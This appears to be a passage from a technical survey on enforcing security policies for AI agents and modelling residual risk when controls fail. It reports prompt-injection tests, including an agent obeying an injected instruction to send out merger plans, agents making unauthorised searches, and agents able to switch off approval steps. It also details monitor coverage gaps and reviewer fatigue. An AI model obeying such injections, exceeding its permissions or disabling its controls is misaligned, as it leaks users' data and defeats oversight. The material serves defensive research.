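FORGE's policy refuses an outgoing message if both untrusted text and sensitive data may have influenced it. Rule 1 classifies an agent as unsafe if it could combine untrusted text, sensitive data and outgoing messages. The policy instead checks each message, so the agent can keep all three capabilities and still send harmless messages. In a small test with an injected instruction to send out secret merger plans, an agent that had only a warning in its prompt obeyed in all five trials. With the policy, FORGE blocked the message in all five, and the agent still completed the harmless version of the task each time.

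FORGE also handled approvals in MALADE, a system whose agents search US drug labels for links between medicines and health problems. The policy permits a search only if the user has the right role and the same agent session has registered an approval. The agents made 40 unauthorised searches in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it, and the final answers were correct in all 15 trials either way. Average trial time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds with FORGE, mostly because blocked agents got the approval and tried again.

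Broader refusal rules can block many more ordinary tasks while stopping few additional attacks. The FORGE policy whose AgentDojo results were reported earlier checks whether the user asked for an action and where its target came from. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a broader policy in the same monitor, which refused every consequential action once untrusted text had entered the agent's context. It lowered the attack success rate only slightly further, to 0.6%, but agents completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks, about half as many as under the narrower policy.

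Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes to remove dangerous permissions before the agent starts. An agent receives a permission only if it passes three filters:

1. The department's ceiling includes it.
2. A classifier that reads the task predicts that the agent will need it.
3. It does not complete a prohibited combination.

The third filter targets Willison's three ingredients. In the example policy, an agent cannot have `database_read` together with permission to send external email or make web requests. If the first two filters grant such a combination, the third removes the external permission. An attacker who manipulates the task description may fool the classifier, but the agent can still receive at most the permissions under the department's ceiling, without the prohibited combinations.

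This design breaks an assumption behind the subtraction argument, because what gets refused depends on which permissions the agent has. Granting an agent `database_read` takes away its external email. So if spamming customers is a forbidden outcome, an agent with both permissions is safe, and removing `database_read` makes it unsafe. The operator can still run one closure on the permissions that remain after filtering, but has to repeat it after every change, including removals.

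Adding that closure to the filter would be useful because a list of prohibited pairs catches only the pairs somebody thought of. Noyan's list of permissions also includes running code. If the agent's programs can open network connections, `database_read` with `code_execute` is as dangerous as `database_read` with web requests, and the filter could derive this automatically from rules.

Noyan has not yet tested the three filters on agents. The paper contributes 600 invented office tasks for a fictional company, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it needs. In the first version, 46 tasks needed a permission above their department's ceiling. Revising both the tasks and the company policy reduced this to three. This shows that generated tasks can help a company find permissions it forgot to grant, but doesn't show how many attacks the filters would stop.

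Shell commands are harder to check, because the text of a command such as `python report.py` does not show what the script will do. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system. It records the command's system calls, holds back its network requests and translates the record into actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

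Tether also keeps a label on every file. If an agent copies a sensitive file over a harmless report, Tether labels the report sensitive and refuses an upload command that it would have accepted before the copy. When Tether cannot determine whether data flowed from one file to another, it treats the data as having flowed.

Tether also combines its rules by deny-overrides. Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that the order of the rules does not matter, that nothing can bypass a policy the operator has marked as required, and that a refused action leaves the labels unchanged. Unlike Cedar, Tether allows any action that no rule covers, so it protects only against what its deny rules cover.

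The evaluation covered 344 attacks and 1,590 harmless runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, and used the same policy for every task except for the initial labels. Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. The scope excludes runs that involve systems Tether cannot trace, such as databases and background programs, although Tether can block all access to them. It also excludes attacks that break no rule about where data may go, which no policy of this kind can recognise.

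### Enforcing a policy and predicting risk

These systems enforce policies while an agent runs. When a request arrives, the program has the requester's identity, the refund amount and the approval status, so it only has to evaluate the policies once. An analyst predicting risk before deployment, however, has to consider every request the agent might make.

The policies can still supply the starting set for a closure. The analyst first fixes the kind of user the agent works for, since a policyholder's agent and an adjuster's agent have different permissions. For each action, a solver searches for a request that the policies would allow, and the closure starts from the actions for which it finds one. At the average speed that Cutler and colleagues measured, 20 actions would take about 1.5 seconds. The search is NP-hard in the worst case, because a policy's conditions can encode any list of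 clauses.

The analyst should ask about approved and unapproved messages separately, because if the question is only whether the agent can ever send a message, the solver will set `approved` to true and return "yes". If the policy is right, the solver finds no way to send an unapproved message, so `send_unapproved` is missing from the starting set. The agent can still send approved messages, and whether they can leak private data depends on the reviewer. Policies don't describe how the reviewer behaves, so the analyst has to add a rule for it, for example one that leads to `leak_by_message` if an attacker can fool the reviewer.

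The cautious way to treat a missing approval also differs between run time and prediction. At run time, a program that finds no approval should refuse the request, so that nothing leaks. A prediction should instead allow for the approval being granted, because assuming it won't be leaves out every message that a careless reviewer might let through.

Policies also don't describe what the allowed actions lead to. A limit of $500 on each refund permits five refunds of $499, which add up to $2,495. A policy can refuse an action because of earlier ones, as in Dogwood, the Cedar-based language described in HKU SPACE's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, but somebody first has to notice that the total matters, which is what the rules in the capability model are for.

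The accuracy of a prediction that subtracts refusals depends on how well they are enforced. The prediction must use the policies actually in force and the same default as the deployed system for requests that no policy covers. The analyst also needs evidence that the agent can't bypass the program that checks the policies, and needs to know how that program handles errors. If the agent runs behind Cedar, the analyst should subtract a refusal only if the policy's author has validated the forbid policy behind it and the requests will contain the information that policy needs. If a forbid policy can fail, the risk model should treat the capability as allowed.

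## What if a control can be switched off or does not see every action?

So far, `approval` has meant that a person reviews every outgoing message for the whole run. In practice, an approval step may cover one agent's messages but not another's, or somebody may turn it off partway through.

### Which agents and actions a control covers

When we pooled a guarded assistant with an unguarded mailer, the model counted the assistant's approval step for both, because the fact `approval` names neither an agent nor an action. We can replace it with a relation, covers(C, G, A), which holds if control C checks every attempt by agent G to perform action A:

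```
active(C), covers(C, G, A)     →  guarded(G, A)
can(G, A), not guarded(G, A)   →  unguarded(A)
can(G, read_private), can(H, read_untrusted), unguarded(send)  →  leak_by_message
```

G and H may be different agents, so the rules still assume that agents can share what they hold. Suppose `approval` is active and the only coverage fact is `covers(approval, assistant, send)`. Then `guarded` holds for the assistant's messages but not for the mailer's. The second rule produces `unguarded(send)`, and the leak follows. If the operator extends the approval step to the mailer and adds `covers(approval, mailer, send)`, the pair is safe.

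The relation also removes the earlier false alarm about the calendar program, which does not need an approval step because it cannot send anything. The test for groups of agents in *Safety is Non-Compositional* cannot make these distinctions, because it uses the union of the agents' capabilities, which does not record which agent has each capability.

The rules are stratified and take little computation to evaluate. With 100 agents, 20 actions and five controls, there are at most 10,000 coverage facts. `leak` depends on each fact through one negation, so omitting a true fact can only cause a false alarm, but including a false one can hide a leak. Operators should therefore avoid a general rule such as "approval covers every agent", because it would also apply to agents installed later, which may not have an approval step.

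### Complete mediation

The fact covers(approval, assistant, send) is true only if the approval step checks every way the assistant can send. If the assistant has a mail tool and a chat tool, and the approval step checks only the mail tool, the fact is false. The operator then has to split `send` into one action per tool and record coverage for each.

Complete mediation means that a control checks every way of performing the action. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, made this a design principle in 1975: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They included start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when the usual checks may not be running. They also drew two consequences that matter for approval steps:

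- The system needs a reliable way to identify who made each request. Without one, an approval step cannot tell the assistant from the mailer, and the agent named in a coverage fact means nothing.
- If the system remembers the result of an earlier check, it has to update that memory when somebody's authority changes. An approval that a reviewer gave on Monday may not justify the same action on Friday.

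### How much of an agent's activity controls check

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) studies the coverage of the controls that companies place around agents. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a call to a remote tool server, a program that the agent starts, or a direct network connection. It then identifies which paths a control can check from each of three positions: a gateway between the agent and its tool servers; the harness, which is the software that runs the model's tool calls; and the kernel, which is the core of the operating system and handles programs' requests to open files and connections.

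| Position of the control | Paths checked | Paths blocked outright | Depends on the set-up | Neither checked nor blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gateway for remote tool calls | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| the same, with direct network connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| the same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| harness | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

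Gateways were the most common type of product that Toyoda and colleagues classified, although they check the fewest paths. Only the kernel position offers broad coverage, but a control there receives little more than file names, network addresses and the history of each program. It cannot apply a rule about customer data in a message because it doesn't receive the message's content. A coverage fact is therefore useful only for rules that the control has enough information to apply.

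Five of the paths bypass every control outside the kernel, so no combination of gateways and harness checks covers them. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining such controls adds information but no coverage. This is too sweeping for a risk model, where a path that is blocked outright can also count as covered. According to their table, the harness checks five of the other paths, and blocking direct network connections as well would deal with one more.

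They tested part of the table by replaying a fixed list of 15 actions without a language model, to make every run the same. They compared each control's log with what an independent sensor in the kernel recorded. Checks in the harness and a gateway covered all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files and starting programs, took effect unchecked. A commercial-style test of the kernel position used ActPlane, which enforces policies there. It checked seven actions and stopped one of them, but missed all seven tool calls and one network action. On these results, the two set-ups together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

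The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table is based on analysis of the designs. "Checked" also means only that the control evaluated the action, not that it made the right decision. But the method is good for obtaining coverage facts. Before each run, guardscope submits an action that the policy must refuse, and starts measuring only after the control refuses it. This is the kind of evidence we required earlier for `approval_confirmed`.

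### A monitor that suspends sending

Even with complete mediation, a control may treat the same action differently at different times. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes a monitor that prohibits sending after a file has been read. The monitor starts in a state where the program may do anything. Reading a file moves the monitor permanently to a second state, where sending is prohibited.

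Suppose our agent has `read_private`, `read_untrusted` and `send`, and a monitor suspends sending once it has read private data. The operator also forbids `spam`, a mass mailing that a stranger's text asks for. We can describe each action by the facts it needs, adds and removes:

| Action | Needs | Adds | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| read the data | `read_private` | `has_private` | `sending_on` |
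| send the data | `has_private`, `read_untrusted`, `send`, `sending_on` | `leak` | |
| send a mass mailing | `read_untrusted`, `send`, `sending_on` | `spam` | |

The fact `sending_on` holds at the start. Reading the data ends all sending, so no order of actions leads to a leak. But if the agent sends the mass mailing first, `spam` occurs, and reading the data afterwards does not undo it.

| Model | `leak` | `spam` |
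|---|---|---|
| closure that ignores the monitor | possible | possible |
| layered rules with "not suspended" | impossible | impossible |
| actions in order | impossible | possible |

The layered rules derive `suspended` from `read_private` and then rule out all sending. The same error occurs with the crashed service, because the rules treat the monitor as triggered whenever the agent could trigger it. The model must track the order of events to get both answers right.

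Several such monitors can run side by side without the interference we saw between the two automatic reviewers. Schneider shows that they jointly enforce all their policies, because any one of them can stop the program. This is deny-overrides applied to sequences of actions. He also requires that the program be unable to change the monitor's state, and that the monitor's definition of "send" include every way of sending, some of which may be hard to find.

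### How hard it is to check every order

Searching the possible orders of actions is a planning problem where the goal is a forbidden outcome and a plan is an attack. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) determined how hard it is to decide whether a plan exists for actions like those in the table. The difficulty depends on what the actions may require and change, and each case corresponds to a kind of control.

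| What actions can do | Does a plan exist? | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| require facts to be present, and add facts | polynomial | fixed for the whole run |
| also require facts to be absent | NP-complete | trips once and stays tripped |
| also remove facts | PSPACE-complete | can go on and off repeatedly |

If a control is fixed, we can determine its effect before the run starts and then compute the closure as usual. *Safety is Non-Compositional* proves that a plan exists exactly when the closure contains the goal. The proof assumes that capabilities persist, so using one never uses it up.

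A control that trips once adds a fact such as `suspended`, and some actions require that fact to be absent. Each useful step adds a fact, so with n facts a shortest attack has at most n steps, and listing them is a short proof that an attack exists. Finding the attack can be hard because an early step may block a later one. For example, each variable in a logical formula can have two actions, "set true" and "set false", each of which trips a control that blocks the other. Further actions mark a clause as satisfied once one of its parts is true. An attack that needs every clause to be satisfied then exists exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true.

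If controls can go on and off repeatedly, an attack may have to pass through a huge number of settings. Twenty switches have over a million, and the shortest plan can be exponentially long in the number of switches. Finding out whether a plan exists still takes little memory. To check whether one state can reach another in at most N steps, an algorithm tries each possible midpoint state and checks the two halves separately, reusing the same memory. For a million steps, it stores only about 20 states at a time, but it may run for a very long time.

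Bylander proved that the problem with removals stays PSPACE-complete even if each action has at most two conditions, each requiring a fact to be present, and changes at most two facts. For actions with only one condition and one effect, the exact complexity was still unknown when Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*. They verified by computer that with six such facts, which allow 64 states, the shortest plan using these actions never has more than 39 steps.

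There is one exception: if every action requires only the presence of facts and changes a single fact, Bylander's problem is polynomial even when some actions remove facts, because an attacker who wants to reach `leak` can skip those actions. Our monitor doesn't fit this case because reading the data both adds `has_private` and removes `sending_on`. Splitting the read into two actions would let the modelled agent read the data without triggering the monitor.

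These results describe the worst case for models with many changing controls, but one monitor that trips once is easy to handle. We compute everything the agent can reach without tripping it, then try each action that trips it and compute what the agent can reach afterwards. With m rules, this takes at most m + 1 of these computations, called closures. With c such monitors, there are roughly mᶜ sequences of tripping actions to try, or 125,000 for 50 rules and three monitors. This method assumes that only the monitors can take an ability away.

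### Assuming that the agent switches controls off

To avoid searching through orders, we can assume that the agent has switched off every control it is able to switch off. In the encoding that lists missing controls, this takes one ordinary rule:

```
edit_settings  →  no_approval
```

If the agent can reach `edit_settings`, the closure contains `no_approval`, and rule 1 can fire. We can check this with a single closure computation, even when turning off the approval step itself requires approval. More generally, we write every condition as the presence of a fact, such as `sending_on` instead of "not suspended", and then treat actions as if they never remove facts. Planning researchers call this the delete relaxation.

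The method finds every attack that the ordered model contains, because no fact that an attack needs ever disappears. But it can combine facts that never hold at the same time. The table shows four agents that all have `read_private`, `read_untrusted` and `send`.

| The agent also has | Verdict | Can it leak? |
|---|---|---|
| `approval` | safe | no |
| `approval`, `edit_settings` | unsafe | yes |
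| `approval`, `edit_settings`, and an alarm that ends the run when a setting changes | unsafe | no |
| the monitor that suspends sending after private data has been read | unsafe | no |

The last two verdicts are false alarms. In the third row, the agent can turn off the approval step, but the run ends before it can send anything. In the fourth, the closure contains both `has_private` and `sending_on`, although the first appears only when the second disappears. So the method treats a monitor that works perfectly as if it were absent. It is still more precise than ignoring controls, which would flag all four agents. An operator can use it as a first pass and then check the possible orders only for the agents it flags.

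### Limiting the number of steps

Another option is to search only for attacks of at most k steps. With 50 actions and a limit of four steps, there are at most 6.25 million four-step sequences. If k is no larger than the size of the model, even the case with reversible controls drops from PSPACE to NP, because an attack that short can be checked in polynomial time. A "safe" verdict then rules out only attacks of at most k steps, so it is most useful if the operator stops the agent after k actions.

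For fixed controls, limiting the length of an attack makes the problem harder. Bylander showed that deciding whether a plan with at most k steps exists is NP-complete, even if every action needs one fact and adds one fact. The attacker has to choose a small set of intermediate steps that serve several goals at once, much as the operator did when choosing the cheapest controls. Without the limit, computing one closure is enough to cover attacks of any length.

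### Keeping the switch out of reach

The operator can also make a control fixed by putting its settings outside the agent's permissions. The starting set alone does not show whether this has worked. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, finding out whether a user called O'Hara could access a certain file means checking whether O'Hara has access, can change who has access, can change who may make that change, and so on. A closure follows this whole chain in one run if the model has a rule for each link. For example, if the agent's programs can write to the settings file, the model needs a rule from `run_code` to `edit_settings`.

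Saltzer and Schroeder also describe how computers protect such a switch. The processor has a privileged mode in which it can change the limits on a program's memory. An ordinary program can turn this mode on only through an instruction that hands control to the supervisor program at the same moment, so the ordinary program never runs its own code with the privilege.

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. The operator sets the policy outside the conversation, and the system protects its own configuration. Text in a document cannot create an approval. An approval applies only to one session and one exact set of parameters, expires after a set time and permits a limited number of uses. A risk model can safely leave out the expiry and the use limit, since both only remove permissions, but it has to record the session and the parameters to avoid applying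 an approval to the wrong action. The system also checks where copied data came from, which caused at least one refusal in six of the 11 harmless file-processing scenarios that Zhang and colleagues tested.

In the guardscope runs with a gateway and harness checks, file writes took effect without any check. Controls in those positions would not protect a settings file, so the operator would need to protect it with file permissions or a control in the kernel.

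### Which policies a guardrail can enforce

A risk model should not assume that a control enforces a policy that no control of its kind could enforce. Schneider proved that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties. These are policies, such as "no sending after reading", for which every violation occurs within a finite number of steps and cannot be repaired by later steps. Such a monitor cannot enforce even some safety properties, such as "nobody waits more than an hour for access", because it cannot stop time from passing.

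Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a guardrail that decides on each action before it happens can enforce a policy if and only if it is a safety policy whose violations the guardrail can recognise with its available memory. Enforcing a policy here means preventing every violation and never interfering with a compliant sequence of actions. The theorem assumes correct answers to questions such as whether a message contains personal data, which real detectors cannot guarantee.

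A guardrail that decides on each action as it comes cannot reliably enforce the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". When the agent proposes a payment, the guardrail cannot determine whether a confirmation will follow. Allowing the payment may lead to a violation that nobody can undo, while blocking it may stop a compliant agent. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would solve the problem, but it would no longer be deciding on each action as it comes.

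*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which has a language for writing rules about the sequence of tool calls. One such rule lets a customer-service agent look up an order only after it has identified the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. Before each tool call, Agent-C adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and uses an SMT solver to check whether the extended record complies with the rules. If it doesn't, the model has to generate a different call.

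On retail and airline tasks, every run with Agent-C complied with the rules. Without it, compliance was 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the policy also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Many guardrails reduce this share, but Agent-C lets the model correct a rejected call.

Some rules about order complicate the risk model more than others. "Identify the customer first" only requires the fact `identified` to be present, so a closure can handle it as long as the identification never lapses. "Send nothing after the customer withdraws consent" describes a control that trips once, or a reversible control if the customer can give consent again. Agent-C's language can also require a later action, such as closing a file after opening it, which raises the same difficulty as Ray's payment example. If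 the agent tries to finish without making the required call, Agent-C can end the session with an error, but it cannot undo the earlier action.

The author of a policy may want to check, before using it, that it can ever block anything. Ray proves that no algorithm can always decide this if the policy language has two counters that can go up and down and that rules can test for zero. The question is in PSPACE if counters can only go up, rules compare each counter only with fixed limits, and the policy's parts are kept separate. This restricted language can still express spending caps, identification before access and a ban on sending after access has ended. As with planning, the analysis is much harder when increases can be undone.

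A blocked action can also change what the agent does next. Ray ran the same 389 tasks with and without a guardrail. In 34 tasks an attack succeeded only without the guardrail, but in five it succeeded only with the guardrail. Deleting the blocked actions from a recording of an unguarded run would not reveal those five attacks, because the agent took a different course after the refusal. A search over all possible orders of actions does not rely on such recordings and includes any alternative that the risk model's rules describe.

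## How should the model treat a control that works only some of the time?

An approval step may be active and apply to every outgoing message, yet still fail because the reviewer clicks "approve" without reading. The rules so far cannot express this. If `approval` is active, rule 1 doesn't fire, so the agent gets the same verdict whether its reviewer stops every leak or only one in ten.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent in a test environment. Once per session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. They refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. A risk model that treats this approval step as a control that always works would leave out the 86%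 of cases in which the testers did not refuse.

### How often people approve the wrong thing

The failure rate of an approval step depends heavily on what the reviewer sees. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 960 requests from an agent, half of them harmful. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but a hidden instruction in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look fine.

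| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| the exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| the user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| the same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

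Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The extra benefit of the summary is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. Also, far less than half of the requests real reviewers see are harmful, which may make them less alert than these volunteers.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task. Participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. A second group first wrote standing rules, but set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The comparison is imperfect because the rules had already settled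 some of the cases. Going beyond the task is also less serious than leaking data. In the first group, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% allowed a public post that the user was travelling.

Reviewers may also get worse as they see more prompts. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

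Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects over seven months. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The agents' code may have improved, though, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver.

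Some users stop reviewing altogether. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of problems, and 80 of those involved automatic approval. A risk model can record automatic approval as `bypass_mode`. Habitual approval is harder to record because the approval step stays on.

### Attaching a number to each control

A control's failure probability is the chance that it lets a forbidden action through when somebody attempts one. Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for the controls. To calculate it, we find the closure for every combination of working and failed controls, then add up the probabilities of the combinations that lead to `leak`. We assume that an attacker tries every available route once.

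Suppose each control fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. In the first arrangement, the agent has `read_private`, `read_untrusted` and `send`, so only the message route exists. That route has two controls, `approval` and a `filter` program that checks outgoing messages for private data. In the second arrangement, the agent has all four capabilities, with `approval` on the message route and `sandbox` on the code route.

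| First control | Second control | Probability | Both on one route | One on each route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | 81% | no leak | no leak |
| works | fails | 9% | no leak | leak |
| fails | works | 9% | no leak | leak |
| fails | fails | 1% | leak | leak |

The residual risk is 1% in the first arrangement and 19% in the second, although both count as safe in a yes-or-no model. In general, two independent controls with failure probabilities p and q leave a risk of pq when both are on the same route, and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) when each is on a separate route.

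These figures are for one attempt per route. If a tired reviewer has an independent 10% chance of missing each message, an attacker who sends ten messages has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. By contrast, a filter that cannot recognise passwords written backwards will miss every message that contains one, but will catch a message it has already caught however often it is resent. The operator therefore has to record whether a failure probability applies to each attempt or to a whole type of attack.

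### When controls fail for the same reason

The multiplication above assumes that the two controls fail independently. Suppose instead that both read the same settings file, and a mistake in it disables both 5% of the time. To keep each control's total failure rate at 10%, its failure rate when the file is correct, r, must satisfy 0.05 + 0.95r = 0.10, which gives r ≈ 5.3%.

With both controls on one route, the risk is now 0.05 + 0.95r², or 5.3%. With one control on each route, it is 1 − 0.95(1 − r)², or 14.7%.

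| Arrangement | Independent failures | 5% shared cause | Highest possible with any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| both on one route | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| one on each route | 19% | 14.7% | 20% |

The figure that assumes independent failures is more than five times too low when the two controls are on one route, but too high when they are on separate routes. A shared cause makes the two failures coincide more often, so a backup is more likely to fail when the first control does, but there are fewer occasions on which either control fails.

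Anthropic's experiment provides data on this because its automatic classifier judged the same 1,053 commands as the testers. The published counts imply the following:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier missed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Of all the commands, 10.4% got past both the classifier and the testers, compared with the 9.5% we would expect if their errors were independent. The gap is small only because the testers missed so much. They caught 13.6% of all the commands, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that the classifier missed. Adding a tester behind the classifier would therefore have reduced missed commands only from 11.0% to 10.4%. However, the testers and the classifier worked separately, and a reviewer who saw only what the classifier had passed might behave differently.

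The design of an approval step can give it a shared cause of failure with a monitor. Hossain and colleagues' consequence summaries depend on a monitor that tracks where the contents of each file came from. In a separate test, this monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. For the violations it missed, a reviewer would see a summary that leaves out the harmful consequence, and would probably miss the violation too.

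### A high blocking rate across many tools

Each additional route with its own control adds another chance of failure. If M controls on separate routes each fail independently with probability p, the chance that at least one route is open is 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ. At a failure rate of 8%, that chance is 22% for three routes and over 99% for 60, although the controls still block 92% of individual attacks.

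In *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, Karunanithi (2026) tested this on tool manifests, which state what each tool may read and where its output may go. Fifteen language models wrote manifests for 114 real tools from four services, and 93 of those tools return restricted data. A manifest that let restricted data go anywhere on the network counted as an error. Karunanithi ran each model's catalogue of manifests through two enforcement programs and tried to send out data from every tool that returns restricted data.

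The manifests blocked 89% of these attacks on average, but 9 of the 15 catalogues still had at least one open route. Giving the models a written policy reduced that number to 6, but the average blocking rate also fell, to 87.5%. An operator who compared only blocking rates would have concluded that the policy made things worse.

If the errors had been independent, practically every catalogue would have been open. Fewer were open because the errors clustered by author. With the written policy, two small models made 155 of the 175 errors, while three frontier models made one error in 279 decisions. That one error left one of the frontier models' catalogues open, even though the catalogue blocked 92 of 93 attacks.

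Karunanithi estimates that, because of this clustering, a catalogue of 200 tools with 60 sensitive sources behaves as if it had about five independent decisions. At an error rate of 8%, this lowers its chance of having an open route from 99% to 35%. But a catalogue with an open route has about 14 faulty sources on average, compared with about five if the errors were independent. The estimate comes from 15 models, 12 of them small, so another group of authors could have a quite different degree of clustering. An open route also only gives an attacker an opportunity, and Karunanithi did not model how likely an attacker would be to find it.

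### What exact figures cost

With two controls, an operator has to compute four closures, one for each combination of working and failed controls. With c controls there are 2ᶜ combinations, which is about a million for 20 controls and a trillion for 40. An operator can use this method to calculate the exact risk for a single agent with a few controls, but not for a large fleet.

The problem is #P-hard, so no quick method solves it in general unless P = NP. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting solutions that are each easy to check. Counting them is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, which is the question in NP.

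Computing residual risk can require solving a hard counting problem. Suppose two controls guard each route, a control can guard several routes, and each of the c controls fails independently with probability ½. Draw each control as a point, and join two points with a line if they guard the same route. A leak is possible exactly when a line joins two failed controls. All 2ᶜ combinations of working and failed controls are equally likely, so the probability of no leak is the number of sets of points in which no two are joined, divided by 2ᶜ. Counting such sets is a standard #P-complete problem, even though each single closure is easy to compute.

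An upper bound takes much less computation than the exact probability. If there are few routes, we can calculate the probability that all the controls on each route fail, then add the results. When we don't know whether failures are independent, we use the smallest failure probability on each route instead of the product, because the controls on a route cannot all fail more often than the most reliable one does. If two routes each have one control that fails 10% of the time, the bound is 20%, compared with an exact figure of 19% if the failures are independent.

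If there are too many routes to list, we can compute one closure to confirm that nothing leaks while all the controls work. A leak then requires at least one control to fail, so its probability is at most the sum of the failure probabilities. This bound holds even if the failures are dependent, but it can be very loose. If a route has two controls that each fail independently 10% of the time, the bound is 20%, while the actual probability that both fail is 1%. For 60 controls that each fail 8% of the time, the bound is 480%, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 100%.

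Another option is random sampling, in which a program repeatedly draws a random set of failures and computes the closure. After 10,000 rounds, the estimate is usually within one percentage point of the model's exact figure. Sampling works poorly for rare events, because a leak with a probability of one in 100,000 would probably not appear in that many rounds.

### Counting a control only if it meets a standard

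A simpler approach keeps the yes-or-no model but requires evidence. A control counts as present only if its measured failure rate is below a stated limit:

```
approval, failure_rate_below_limit(approval)  →  approval_works
read_private, read_untrusted, send, not approval_works  →  leak_by_message
```

These rules are stratified, so one layered evaluation is enough. An approval step like the one in Anthropic's experiment would not count under any sensible limit. But the verdict can be far from the actual risk, as these examples with a limit of 5% and independent failures show:

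| Configuration | Verdict | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| one route, one control that fails 4.9% of the time | safe | 4.9% |
| one route, one control that fails 5.1% of the time | unsafe | 5.1% |
| one route, two controls that each fail 10% of the time | unsafe | 1% |
| 20 routes, each with a control that fails 4% of the time | safe | 56% |

The operator can fix the problem in the third row by applying the limit to all the controls on a route together, provided somebody has measured how often they fail together. To fix the problem in the last row, the operator has to lower the limit as the number of routes grows. Karunanithi shows that keeping the total risk below ε with M independent decisions requires a failure rate of at most 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/M) per decision, which is roughly ε/M. For a total of 5% over 20 routes, that is about 0.25% per control. By the sum bound, a limit of ε/M is enough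 even if the failures are not independent.

To be 95% confident that a control fails less than 1% of the time, the operator needs about 300 representative tests without a failure. To be equally confident that it fails less than 0.25% of the time, the operator needs about 1,200.

Whether a control counts as present can depend on the test cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, but 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. If the limit for misses were 10%, the classifier would count as present on the synthetic cases but absent on the real ones. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as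 having consented. Tests that contain only obvious theft would reveal little about that weakness.

### Checks that a program can decide exactly

Some controls need no estimate of how often they misjudge an action, because a program can determine exactly whether the action is allowed. For example, before an airline agent cancels a ticket, a program can compare the ticket's owner with the customer. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) call these checks symbolic guardrails in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They examined 126 requirements from three benchmarks for agents in airline service, cars and medical records, and judged that symbolic guardrails could enforce 93 of them (74%). Language models generated the medical policy, so the share might differ for a hospital's real rules.

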